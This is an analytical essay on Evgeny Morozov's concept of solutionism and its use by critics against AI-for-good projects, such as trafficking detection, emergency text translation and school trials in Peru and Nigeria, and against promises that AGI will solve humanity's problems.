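# Solutionism: Evgeny Morozov's critique and its use against AI for good, AGI promises and AI safety

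## What Morozov means by solutionism

Solutionism is the name that Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born writer on technology and politics, gave in 2013 to the habit of treating complex, contested situations as defined problems with engineered solutions, without first asking whether the problem is correctly described or exists at all. Many other writers have since adopted the word, often as "techno-solutionism", a looser label for the belief that technology can solve complex social problems. Critics of artificial intelligence now use it against three targets. The first is AI for good, projects that apply AI to social aims such as health, education, humanitarian aid or the environment. The second is the promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, will solve the world's problems. Morozov has a separate name, AGI-ism, for the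 ideology behind that promise. The third is AI safety, the field that studies and tries to prevent serious harm from AI, and in particular alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

People who use the word today often mean only that some gadget will not cure some social ill. Morozov meant more than that.

### The definition

Morozov set out the idea in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), in pages that the Canadian magazine Policy Options republished. He writes that Silicon Valley plans to improve just about everything, and that its planners recast social situations either as neatly defined problems with computable solutions or as self-evident processes that the right algorithms could optimise. Solutionism is his name for the ideology that legitimises such plans. He borrowed the word from architecture and urban planning, where it is a pejorative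 term for a preoccupation with monumental, crowd-pleasing answers to complex, fluid and contentious problems. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, an interview of May 2013, he told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that he had been writing "silicon mentality" until he found the better word in something he was reading on a plane.

Morozov disputes the definition of the problem first and the remedy second, if at all. He quotes the design theorist Michael Dobbins, who complains that solutionists presume the problem instead of investigating it and reach for the answer "before the questions have been fully asked".

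Schüll asked Morozov whether human beings are solutionist by nature. He agreed that solving problems is normal, but argued that sensors, smartphones and social networks make possible types of solution that did not exist fifteen years earlier, and that people then look for things to fix with them. Inefficiency in politics comes to look like a defect because a tool exists to remove it, without anyone having to argue in political philosophy that it is one. One of his examples is a rubbish bin with a camera that awards points for recycling, which lets a household score well without learning why recycling might be a good idea.

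Morozov acknowledges that earlier writers made similar criticisms. Ivan Illich had attacked professional schooling and medicine, Jane Jacobs urban planners, Michael Oakeshott rationalists, and James Scott states that force their subjects into forms officials can read. Morozov says some readers would add Friedrich Hayek, who criticized central planners. Several of these writers focused on governments, whereas Morozov finds the most eager solutionists of his day in Silicon Valley.

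### Three claims and one example

The word "solutionism" combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. Morozov's example of online education helps distinguish them. Start-ups such as Coursera offered courses to hundreds of thousands of students, who graded one another's work and never met an instructor.

Morozov says solutionists misdescribe the problem. A platform that streams lectures and averages marks treats education as the delivery of information plus a score. He cites the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who holds that education is the training people need to make use of information. Adam Falk, then president of Williams College, reported from research at the college that the best predictor of students' intellectual success was how much face-to-face contact they had with professors, ahead of their subject or grades. Falk argued that an average of letter grades from five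 random classmates is not equivalent to a trained teacher's detailed response.

The example supports this claim fairly well, but Morozov himself says only that online tools fail at education if education means learning to think critically. Someone who wants to learn enough statistics for a new job has a different problem, and a video course may solve it. Falk's finding is also weaker than it looks, because it is a correlation from one small college, and we can't learn anything from it about people whose alternative to Coursera is no course at all.

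Morozov's boldest claim is that much of what solutionists attack is not a problem. Inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity, he argues, are often "virtues in disguise". For the courses, this would mean that the slow, expensive hours a professor spends on one student's essay are the education itself. If Falk is right, that is true of those hours, but it is not obviously true of everything else a university spends money on, and "often" leaves open which inefficiencies deserve protection. Morozov offers no general rule. When Schüll asked him about an ethics of algorithms, he answered that different values are at stake in different domains and that one has to know the particular case. So anyone who makes this claim has to show how the inefficiency, ambiguity or opacity benefits people in that case.

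He also claims that cheap fixes reduce support for harder reforms. He grants that peer-graded courses and seminars would coexist in an ideal world, but administrators watch costs, so the approach that produces the most graduates per dollar is likely to win, even if it rests on a poor idea of education. Researchers could test this prediction by looking for colleges that cut seminars, or shelved plans for better ones, because a cheaper course had become available. Without such evidence, the argument establishes only that administrators have a motive to make these cuts. Still, it applies widely, because a tool can crowd out better reforms even when it works as promised and its makers understood the problem.

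This critique goes beyond an older complaint about the technological fix. The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised that term in the 1960s to recommend solving social problems through clever technology, with little or no change in social behaviour. His critics usually reply that the fix will not work or that it treats a symptom, but they can still agree with him on what the problem is. Morozov says he is not offering another version of that complaint, since his first book, *The Net Delusion*, already discussed at length technological fixes for "wicked" problems (those with no agreed formulation and no final answer). A solutionist project can succeed by its own measure and still be a mistake. If a trial found that peers' grades matched professors' grades to the decimal point, it would answer the complaint that peer grading is unreliable, but it would not answer Morozov's objection. This makes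 his charge deeper but also hard to test, because a project's success does not count against it.

In the book, Morozov pairs solutionism with Internet-centrism, his term for the conviction that "the Internet" has made the times revolutionary and supplies the model for reforming everything else. He uses the quotation marks to separate the physical network from the story people tell about it, much as the French philosopher Bruno Latour separated the historical Louis Pasteur from "Pasteur", the national hero who came to stand for the work of many other scientists and of whole movements. People who believe the story take Wikipedia as a model for politics and Amazon's reviews as a model for criticism. Morozov thought that his attack on solutionism would lose more than half its power without the attack on Internet-centrism, but critics now apply the word "solutionism" to AI without mentioning the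 Internet, which suggests otherwise.

### Is it a conservative argument?

Morozov himself notes that his repeated warnings against schemes of improvement can make him sound like a conservative. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the social theorist Albert Hirschman sorted the standard objections to progressive reform into perversity (the reform makes the problem worse), futility (it achieves nothing) and jeopardy (it endangers a hard-won gain). Morozov admits to using all three. His warning that cheap courses will deprive seminars of resources, for example, is an argument from jeopardy.

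He denies the label because he does not recommend inaction. Climate change, obesity and falling trust in politics are important, he writes, and demand immediate action, although each can be described in more than one way. He objects to the idea that urgency makes any clean new technology a legitimate response. The interview with Schüll gives a better sense of what he would do instead. She pointed out that apps for giving up smoking rest on quite different theories of behaviour, since some reward the smoker, some nudge and some try to raise awareness. Morozov was willing to group them together wherever they replace laws on industry, because they all regulate the citizen and leave unchanged the framework in which the citizen lives. He made a similar complaint about food companies that print calorie counts and then treat this as relieving them of any duty to cut the sugar.

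That is a case for more regulation, so the denial is credible. But Hirschman's three arguments are still a problem, because anyone can make them about any reform. A law on sugar might also backfire, do nothing or endanger something valuable. Morozov needs evidence for each warning as much as the conservatives did.

### The reviews of 2013 and the case for solving problems

Alison Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, thought solutionism was much the stronger of the book's two ideas. She thought the best chapters were the ones about matters on the border between the social and the technical, such as predictive policing, where police forces use crime data to decide where to send officers. She thought internet-centrism was weak because Morozov could not discuss what might really be different about the Internet without falling under his own critique. She also thought the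 book said too little about power. She wrote that its ideal person is a nineteenth-century intellectual on a stroll, open to happy accidents, and she recommended feminist scholarship on science and technology as a corrective. The remarks about apps and industry show that Morozov had a view about power in 2013. But Powell had a point, and his later work said more about power, as she had wanted, though it drew more on Marx than on feminism.

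Daniel Castro was less friendly in *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed*, a review for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours technology. He wrote that Morozov gives no convincing reason to leave social problems unsolved, beyond the weak observation that solutions have side effects. This misreads Morozov, who says explicitly that many of the problems demand action. Castro's objection to Morozov's picture of engineers is stronger. He says Morozov writes as if technologists cared only about efficiency, and ignores a movement in computing that tries to design around the values of users and communities, as well as years of public argument among technologists over privacy, security and intellectual property.

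Morozov describes with approval an "erratic" radio whose sound gets worse as the household uses more energy. He denies that it is solutionist, because it creates a problem instead of fixing one. Castro objects that the radio exists to make people aware of their energy use, which sounds like solutionism to him. Morozov told Schüll that the radio unsettles people and prompts them to think about the system without pushing them towards one answer, whereas a canteen that puts the vegetables in front of the meat steers them towards the vegetables. That difference is real, but someone still chose the household's consumption, and not the power company's fuel, as the problem to think about. Morozov came close to conceding as much about a gadget of his own, a safe with a timed lock in which he shut his phone and Internet cable so that he could write. He said one could call it a neoliberal approach,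 a private solution that does nothing to change the larger context, but he defended it on the ground that he used the time to write criticism of such solutions.

Schüll herself objected to Morozov's evidence. She had spent time among members of the Quantified Self movement, who track their sleep, weight or mood in numbers, and found them reflective, playful and aware of human inconsistency, unlike the number-worshippers in the book. Morozov answered that he had relied on the manifestos of the movement's leading figures because he was studying a discourse, and that he could not stand the people. Others who make the charge of solutionism can share this weakness, because a manifesto shows what a movement promises but is poor evidence of what its members do.

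Jason Crawford, founder of the nonprofit The Roots of Progress, applies Morozov's insult to himself with pride in *Why I'm a proud solutionist* (2021). He rejects the choice between optimists, who can be too quick to play down the problems of technology, and pessimists, who can be too reluctant to believe in solutions. He prefers people who are brutally honest about a crisis and work just as hard to solve it. His model is William Crookes, the British physicist and chemist, who warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1898 that the country was at grave risk of running out of food. Population was growing exponentially and farmland could not keep pace. Only higher yields would help, but these depended on nitrogen fertiliser, and supplies from the salts of the Chilean desert and the guano of the Peruvian islands were running out. Chemistry provided a solution in the 1910s,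 when German industry began to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air.

It is a strong example, and Morozov could accept nearly all of it. Crookes did what Dobbins asks for, working through figures for wheat and land from every major European country before he called for anything. His problem could also be stated as a quantity of nitrogen, which few people had reason to dispute. Crawford's wider programme is more mixed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible* (2021) lists poverty, climate change, pollution, job loss and pandemics among the problems his organisation hopes to see solved, and reports his view that exaggerated fears of risk can stall progress. Searching for a vaccine is much like searching for nitrogen, but people disagree about what makes job loss a problem. Some think the trouble is lost wages, others lost standing or the power of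 employers, and each description calls for a different remedy. Crawford and Morozov disagree about how many of the world's problems resemble Crookes's.

### From better gadgets to collective experiment

In 2013 Morozov proposed modest alternatives: appliances that provoke thought, boards that audit algorithms, and laws on industry. By 2024 he wanted something larger. His essay *The AI We Deserve*, the centre of a Boston Review forum (2024), asks what computing might have become without the Cold War. It traces the trouble to the AI field's first idea of intelligence. The General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957, looked for means to a given end and worked best when the goal was clear and the rules stayed fixed. Early neural networks also needed a defined target. Morozov argues that AI's founders reduced intelligence to solving problems,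 much as solutionists later did with politics, and left out curiosity, play and the discovery of new aims. In his account, this approach mainly benefited the military, corporate and government bureaucracies that he calls the Efficiency Lobby.

Morozov contrasts this with an idea from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm imagined a Stone Age man out for a walk, with nothing much on his mind, who notices a stone that might do for a spearhead. Only then does he decide to make a spear, and if it goes wrong he may make something else from the stone. Storm called this way of working "eolithism". Morozov calls the wider capacity "ecological reason", a form of intelligence in which people discover and revise their ends while they work with the means. He found a little of it in his own life. He cannot code, but in less than an afternoon he had ChatGPT build him an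 app that joined three AI services and produced stories for his language study. He noted, however, that one of the services charged $99 a month and that the companies had no reason to encourage users to share or reuse what they had made.

Morozov does not think play is enough. Without politics, he concludes, the eolithic spirit easily turns into solutionism. Seymour Papert, an AI pioneer at MIT who turned to playful education with computers, ended up with what Morozov calls the ill-fated scheme to give every child a laptop. Morozov prefers Latin American work of the early 1970s, such as the "numerical experimentation" of the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky, who wanted to use computers to show the costs and consequences of rival paths of national development so that citizens could choose among them. In such projects, he writes in Boston Review, people posed the problem politically first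 and technologically afterwards. Wendy Liu made the underlying point in her Boston Review response to him, writing that promoters of AI would sooner pretend that we all want the same things, because judging between competing values is annoying and messy.

Other respondents thought Morozov had blamed the wrong thing. Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, share his dislike of corporate control over AI but see no reason to give up on goals. "Solving problems and pursuing goals is not a bad thing," they write, pointing out that Morozov built his own app for the explicit goal of learning languages. They propose treating AI models as a public good, and cite BLOOM, an open language model from the research collaboration BigScience, and SEA-LION, which the government of Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist whose work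 Morozov's essay discusses, objected that a choice between efficiency and playfulness leaves out human care. He argued that a world full of uncaring playful machines would be no better than one full of uncaring efficient ones. He also doubted that control by the world's existing governments would improve on corporate control, and asked what the "radical political project" that Morozov calls for would be.

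In his reply, Morozov says they misread him. The man with the stone does have long-term projects and problems to solve, but he starts without a fixed plan and reinterprets his ends as he goes. Care is central to this picture. The political project would look for a non-capitalist path of development, in a form each country would have to work out for itself. The first part of this answer returns him to his 2013 position, that the fault lies in defining the problem too early, not in solving problems as such. But he also concedes a good deal to Schneier and Sanders. If goals are acceptable, what matters is who sets them and whether anyone can reopen them, which is close to their complaint about companies that decide such things in secret.

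The following year he told the left that taking control of those decisions would not be enough either. *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter in December 2025, argues against the economic historian Aaron Benanav's design for a post-capitalist economy, in which elected boards would distribute investment by several criteria at once, such as ecology, care and free time. Morozov objects that democratic procedure assumes people already know what they value, whereas with AI they form their values by using it. Nobody voted on what chatbots would do to authorship, teaching or intimacy, and users and product teams are working that out now. A board could decree that AI be fair, private and frugal with energy, and people would still feel that someone had designed it without consulting them. He calls instead for institutions of collective experiment, in which cities, cooperatives and movements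 would run their own AI projects, live with the results, and change or abandon the projects.

Benanav replied in *A Real Political Economy of Technology* (The Ideas Letter) that money, computing power and energy are scarce, so somebody has to choose which experiments grow. If an AI system for one school district's curriculum took a fifth or more of the education sector's annual investment budget, other priorities would be delayed. He therefore sees experiment and political selection as two parts of one process, and his boards are meant to make the choice visible and open to dispute.

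In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, published early in 2026, Morozov protested that he had asked for experiments "at scale, with real resources" all along, and that his worry was the alienation people feel when a distant committee hands them ready-made values. He argues that capitalism now holds people's loyalty by promising new powers and new worlds, which he calls its "techno-solutionist infrastructure", and he wants socialism to compete on that ground. He suspects that most people would choose colonising Mars over debating which lights to switch off at home. This is a considerable change from his earlier book, which mocked Silicon Valley for wanting to improve everything. Experiments on the scale he now wants also need a funder, who will have to say at least roughly what they are for before anyone has lived with the results.

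## The charge against AI-for-good projects

Morozov's term "solutionism" entered AI ethics through research on fairness. In 2019 a group of computer scientists and social scientists warned the designers of fair algorithms about a "solutionism trap", the failure to see that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. One of their examples was software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Engineers who begin with the software can keep improving it and account for more of its social setting without ever asking whether to build it. The group wanted them to find out first whether missing a court date is, in practice, a sign of poverty.

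AI-for-good projects are an obvious target for Morozov's critique, because it is awkward to ask whether a project with a good cause should exist. "Techno-solutionism" had become a familiar term in papers about these projects by 2025 and 2026, but its meaning had shifted.

### How the definition loosened

The 2019 warning, close to Morozov's own, was that designers should be wary where people disagree about what fairness is, because code fixes one definition in place. Later authors shortened it. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes the trap as a mistaken belief that technical solutions "alone" can solve complex social and political problems. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines technological solutionism as the expectation that technology can solve all social problems. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues,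 2026) uses nearly the same words.

If solutionism means believing that technology can solve all social problems, the charge applies to hardly anyone. If it means believing that technology alone can solve them, the charge is more useful but easy to answer. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) already rejects the idea that technology can "solve" injustice by itself, and looks for ways in which computing can support other approaches without supplanting them. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has described the problem correctly. Suppose a school buys software that predicts truancy and hires two counsellors to act on its warnings. Nobody there thinks technology is enough, but they may still have the wrong problem if the pupils stay away because of something that happens at the school. Using "solutionism" to mean faith in technology alone keeps Morozov's warning that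 technology will fall short, but tends to lose his warning that the problem itself may be misdescribed.

Some authors criticize both how a problem is described and the remedy proposed for it. *AI Development for the Public Interest* also tells designers to keep asking which problems deserve attention, and why these rather than others. In *Ask before you Build*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) define the techno-solutionist mindset as the belief that complex social problems can be reduced to datasets and solved by automation, which covers both description and remedy. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* accuses AI ethics itself of "ethical solutionism". For example, a common response to discrimination by algorithms is to adopt a narrow mathematical definition of fairness, which leaves in place many of the conditions that produce the harm.

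### AI against human trafficking

Nair and colleagues, based mostly at McGill University and the Mila AI institute in Montreal, set out to detect human trafficking in online escort advertisements. Other researchers had already built programs that classify such advertisements, image-recognition systems that search photographs for signs of trafficking, and maps of suspected "hotspots" for police and charities. Few causes are better, so this work is hard to argue against.

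Anyone who builds such a detector has to assume that trafficking leaves traces a program can learn, that the advertisements contain them, and that detection is the right goal. The team found that much of the earlier work also treats exploitation as either present or absent. Some of it assumes that pimps write the advertisements, which ignores people who write their own. The supposed risk factors include ethnic labels, words such as "queer" or "trans", certain sexual services and poor English.

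A false alarm from such a system can put people who do sex work by choice under police surveillance, and can retraumatise victims. In Canada, migrant sex workers would be much more exposed to this than others, because the authorities already use anti-trafficking law disproportionately against them. Monitoring can also do harm without any alarm, because sex workers who fear it censor what they write and lose income. Even a correct alarm may be unwelcome, because some survivors do not want to press charges or be rescued, and some fear the criminal justice system more than their traffickers.

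This last point goes beyond the usual complaint about biased data. Better data could reduce the false alarms, but even a perfect detector would bring the police to people who did not want them.

The team's method, which they call Radical Questioning, has five steps, and developers are supposed to start on them before they design anything:

1. Ask what the social problem is, who defined it that way and who benefits from the definition.
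2. Work out who will use the tool, who will own it and whom it will affect, and involve the people closest to the harm directly, not only through charities that speak for them.
3. Learn where those people disagree about justice, consent and what would count as success.
4. Ask who will answer for the tool's mistakes, and whether obeying the law is enough. Privacy law may permit the use of "public" advertisements in ways that still hurt the people who posted them.
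5. Keep taking criticism, including criticism that would end the project.

Because of the questions, the Montreal team gave up detection and turned to a tool that helps survivors manage and preserve evidence. The new project has less automation and an advisory board that includes survivors.

This is a persuasive argument for asking first, but it is weak evidence about outcomes, since Nair and colleagues report no error rates for the detectors and no results from the new tool. They also admit that a team unwilling to change its goals can turn the exercise into a performance. And the new tool serves different people from those a detector is meant to find. Survivors who have escaped can keep evidence and sit on a board, while someone whom a trafficker still controls may be able to do neither. The team may be right that detection would mostly have found the wrong people, but establishing that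 would require counting true and false alarms.

### Emergency texts, waste sorting and complaints to the state

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a service that lets people in an Ohio city of 900,000 text the emergency number in 55 languages. In September 2025 two of the authors visited the call centre with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali. The software was designed only for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text almost entirely in Latin letters. The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data. No human translator checks the output, and the person texting gets no notice that a machine is translating.

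One visit with two testers cannot establish an error rate, but it showed that the claim of "55 languages" overstated what the service could do. Court and colleagues, citing Morozov, call the episode solutionism, and add that technology often helps when it has a supportive social setting. But most of what they found is a poor product for a correctly described problem. People in danger need to make themselves understood, and software that could read Nepali written in Latin letters would help them.

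Their better point is that machine translation looks helpful compared with no help at all, but may be a step backwards from the human interpreters the city already provides for voice calls. Those interpreters took part in about 4,000 of the 670,000 calls in 2024. One local news report had already presented the texting service as a replacement for interpreters, contrary to the service's stated purpose.

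This is a small version of Morozov's claim that cheap fixes drive out better ones. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker make the claim about climate policy as a whole in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report for Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik. They define digital solutionism as the belief that technology, especially AI, can resolve complex problems without fundamental change to economic structures, consumption or political power. This is the same idea as Weinberg's technological fix, except that Weinberg approved of it. They argue that solutionism can divert investment, research and political attention from other measures, such as producing and consuming less, while AI makes harmful industries, including fossil-fuel extraction, more efficient. This is plausible, but they do not estimate how much money is diverted, and their method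 could not have produced an estimate. They reviewed existing literature and held six interviews, which they describe as illustrations rather than primary evidence.

In one of those interviews, an employee of a waste-robotics company recalled its attempt to build a single model that would understand every kind of waste anywhere. The work was very costly, and staff began to suspect that such a model was not "a well-defined thing". Customers don't agree on what good sorting is, since some want to process as much waste as possible, while others want to recover as much recyclable material as possible. The company changed course. Engineers can evidently discover that they have misdescribed a problem when they try to solve it.

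In his August essay *The downside of robot solutionism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) objects to the remedies proposed in The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state*. The article warns of "agentic flooding", in which citizens use AI to file more tax appeals, welfare claims and challenges to parking tickets than officials can handle. It proposes fewer entitlements, fewer procedural rights and a government remade around AI, in which a planning system might decide automatically whether a housing development meets the code. Farrell compares the article's author to Abelard Snazz, a consultant in Alan Moore's comics who responds to a planet's crime wave with robot police, then adds robot robbers, until ordinary life becomes impossible. He sees a real-world parallel in American health insurance, where doctors use chatbots to write requests for approval and one physician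 expects insurers to use AI to refuse them. Farrell thinks it unrealistic to assume that citizens who lose one way of objecting will not find another.

A comic strip and one doctor's expectation do not prove that such a spiral will happen in Britain, but the proposal does describe the problem from only one side. The Economist writes that citizens are frustrated by the poor deal they get from the authorities and are using AI to claim "their dues", but it treats the number of claims as the problem to fix. If the claims are sound, the fault lies in the decisions that people are appealing against. The example also weakens Morozov's defence of inefficiency, because the tedium of appealing used to hold the numbers down by wearing people out, whether or not their claims were sound.

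### What the researchers reply

Many of the people who build AI for good accept the warning. Majumdar and colleagues, four Pennsylvania State University researchers who work in the field, studied why so few of its projects come into use. They cite a McKinsey estimate that 72 per cent never leave research and development. Between March and August 2025 they interviewed 26 researchers and grouped their answers by theme. They recruited people who had published at the field's workshops and conference tracks, along with those people's co-authors. The study covered 38 projects, including five of the team's own.

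Most of the obstacles were not technical. Doctoral students need publications, and months of engineering for a charity may not produce any. Charities depend on volunteers who come and go. One project spent months looking for data before the partner organisation realised it had never collected them. Systems that work still need someone to pay for their upkeep. One researcher had won over a senior official with a plan to use AI in wildlife conservation, and then met the rangers, who told the visitors, "We don't need AI." They said the poachers had better guns than they did, and they wanted better guns and better shoes.

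Majumdar and colleagues answer the charge of techno-solutionism by saying that they do not assume AI is appropriate or sufficient everywhere, and that poor communities also need informed policies and sustained investment in public institutions. They call AI "one potential tool" in that larger effort. In keeping with this view, their interviewees advise researchers to start with "quick wins", such as a simple regression that answers a question the charity already has, and to leave technical novelty for later. The interviews also make displacement seem a smaller worry, because a project that never gets past the prototype may waste a charity's time but is unlikely to crowd out a reform.

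This answers the loose charge well but Morozov's only in part. The study is about what prevents deployment, so it classifies the rangers' remark as a case of "divergent priorities", one more obstacle to deployment. Morozov would say that the rangers had correctly described their problem. The sample has the same slant, since most interviewees are academics in rich countries and the team did not interview rangers or charities.

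*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) gives a rough measure of how often researchers don't specify where a problem occurs. It surveyed 112 papers on "agentic" AI for social good, roughly systems that plan, monitor or coordinate in pursuit of a goal. It found that 73 per cent named no place in the title or abstract, though some authors surely had a country in mind. Only a quarter of all the papers reported any deployment or small test. Papers on health or the environment named a place in 37 to 40 per cent of cases, and papers on institutions and social policy in only 13 per cent. One would hope for the reverse, because a system that allocates public resources depends heavily on local law and politics.

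### Two trials in schools

The two sides disagree about whether a technical fix helps when the institution around it stays the same, and whether it becomes a substitute for changing that institution. Randomised trials in schools, in which chance decides who gets the technology, provide good evidence on the first question. Peru ran such a trial of One Laptop per Child, which Morozov called ill-fated, and *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) traces the results over a decade. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria of tutoring with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

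| | Laptops in Peru (Cueto and colleagues) | AI tutoring in Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 531 rural primary schools | 1,328 pupils, typically aged 15, at nine secondary schools; 759 took the final test |
| Duration | Laptops from 2009; data from 2007 to 2019 | Six weeks in 2024 |
| What pupils received | A laptop each | Twelve 90-minute sessions after school, in pairs, with a teacher guiding |
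| Comparison group | Schools outside the programme, which received some laptops from 2011 | Pupils with no extra sessions |
| Effect on test scores | No significant effect; any gain was below 0.05 standard deviations | 0.31 standard deviations overall, 0.24 in English, 0.21 on the regular English exam |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.31 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group to ahead of about 62 per cent of it, and a gain of 0.05 would move the same pupil ahead of 52 per cent.

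The Peruvian laptops had no effect on whether pupils finished school or went to university, and the share who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point. Control schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil by 2019, which could hide a benefit, but the findings were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in access was wider. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) examine teaching as a possible reason. The plan included 40 hours of training for teachers. More teachers received training, but their digital skills did not improve, and they used computers in lessons only a little more than before. Pupils used the laptops at home and became better at using them, but their language, memory and reasoning did not improve.

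The Nigerian gain is large for a school programme, since De Simone and colleagues cite a median of 0.10 across trials in poorer countries. It is not clear how much of it came from the chatbot, because the programme group also had up to 18 hours of extra study, on curriculum topics and with a teacher in the room, while the comparison group had no extra sessions. A third group with the same sessions and no chatbot would have shown what the chatbot added. More than a third of the programme group and half of the comparison group did not take the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for the missing tests, but it fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. Pupils who were already stronger or better off gained more. The researchers predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, but this assumes that each extra session helps as much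 as the last, and six weeks is too short to test that.

The two results are consistent. Cueto and colleagues note that where technology has raised scores in developing countries, the gains often came from structured programmes that added teaching time and guidance, and the Nigerian pupils had both. Laptops did not raise test scores in largely unchanged classrooms, whereas a chatbot used within an organised programme was associated with gains. This supports the researchers who call AI one tool among several. It also counts against the view that only reform will help, because the Nigerian programme left the school system as it was and needed only a three-day course for teachers, a set of careful prompts and the computer labs that the schools already had.

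Neither trial measures displacement. Each compares pupils or schools inside the programme with others in the same system at the same time. If Peru's government paid for laptops with money that would otherwise have trained teachers, schools in both groups lost that training, and the comparison between them can't reveal the loss. The same would be true if Nigerian officials put off hiring English teachers because they were pleased with the chatbot.

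De Simone and colleagues estimate that the programme produced the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary schooling per $100, which gives a ministry some basis for comparing it with other uses of the money. If the estimate holds up, displacing a weaker programme would be an improvement, and critics would have to identify a better reform that was displaced and show that it had been likely to happen. To find such cases, researchers would need to compare whole districts or countries that adopted a technology with similar ones that did not, and track their budgets, hiring and reform plans for years afterwards.

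## The charge against promises that AGI will solve the world's problems

Peru already had its laptops, so it could test them. AGI is still in development, and its developers promise far more from it than better exam results. Much of the argument is therefore about what they say and assume.

### The promises

When Demis Hassabis sought investors for the AI company DeepMind in 2010, his business plan was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". He recalled this in a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, saying he had meant it, though by "everything else" he had meant the big questions in science. He now applies the phrase more widely, and told the students he was sure AI would help with climate, energy and disease.

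Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in 2022, writing on Twitter that AGI "is probably necessary for humanity to survive" because our problems seem too big to solve without better tools. Morozov quotes the post in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the New York Times essay in which he coined the term AGI-ism. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman wrote that AGI could increase abundance, boost the economy and help people discover new scientific knowledge, though he did not expect "an unqualified utopia". By September 2024 he listed "fixing the climate" among coming triumphs, as Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes.

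A month later Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, admitted that AI's demand for energy would be a problem. He thought the world would miss its climate goals anyway, because "we are not organized to do it", and said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, quotes these remarks in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* and points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. Schmidt testified to a House committee in April 2025. According to a member's statement in the records of the US Congress (2025), his position is that the country needs every source of energy and that AI will then develop solutions to climate change.

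OpenAI's more recent language is milder than the 2022 talk of AGI rescuing humanity. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set the company the goal to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, concede that a good future "will not happen automatically", and say that people will still decide what is worth doing. Investors still hear grander claims. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that SpaceX's pitch for its share sale that June depended heavily on the claim that AGI or something beyond it is close. She summarises the underlying belief as the view that such a machine will solve all of humanity's problems, so there is a moral duty to build it fast and at any cost.

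### Morozov's essay

Morozov defines AGI-ism as an ideology whose followers believe that AGI is inevitable, that it will benefit everyone once it is safe, and who see no better way to fix humanity's problems. He calls it a child of neoliberalism, by which he means the belief that markets and private firms outperform public institutions and that efficiency comes before other social aims. He thinks both share Margaret Thatcher's conviction that there is no alternative. He expects AGI-ism to reinforce three neoliberal biases, and gives examples of each.

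The market bias is the belief that private firms do better than public ones. Uber offered itself to cities as a form of public transport, with low fares that investors subsidised while they waited for self-driving cars. When the cars did not arrive, the investors wanted their money back, and fares went up for riders who had come to depend on the service. Morozov predicts the same pattern for AGI, with cheap services first and then "the ugly retrenchment". He adds that AGI does not have to exist to do this kind of harm. Theranos harmed people by selling American health care a supposedly revolutionary blood test that never worked.

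Morozov uses "adaptation bias" to mean a preference for helping people cope with a bad situation over changing it. In 2017 a technology venture offered Chicago subway riders rewards for travelling outside the rush hour, because its creators thought raising public funding for the trains was too difficult. Morozov sees the same bias in Altman, who worried in 2023 about how fast institutions could adapt to AI. Morozov asks why institutions should only adapt when they could have plans of their own.

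The efficiency bias puts measurable output above other values. Doctors complain that hospitals favour profitable elective surgery over emergency care. By contrast, a university subsidises a Renaissance history class with a handful of students because it values something besides revenue. Morozov fears that an AGI brought in to "fix" such institutions would account for their figures but not their purpose. He would prefer a government crash programme for culture and education, since people also owe their intelligence to libraries, scholarships and decent schools.

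The Uber example is the best of these because it describes a mechanism in which a subsidy creates dependence, which later lets the company charge more. The Chicago example is weak because a well-funded transit agency might still want to fill its empty mid-morning trains, and Morozov does not show that the rewards delayed any investment. The hospital example supports his view that a profit target can distort an institution, but the hospitals' problems did not depend on AI, so the example is little help in judging what AGI would add.

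### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a related charge in 2025. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over all other means and ends. Its example is Schmidt's remarks on the climate. People can weigh the cost of a data centre against the benefit of a particular flood model, but not against a machine that will solve everything. The institute argues that earlier solutionists at least had to explain how their gadgets would work, whereas promoters of AGI need only say that it will transform things. It also worries that if AGI is seen as the answer to hospitals' problems, AI engineers will be treated as greater experts on nursing than nurses.

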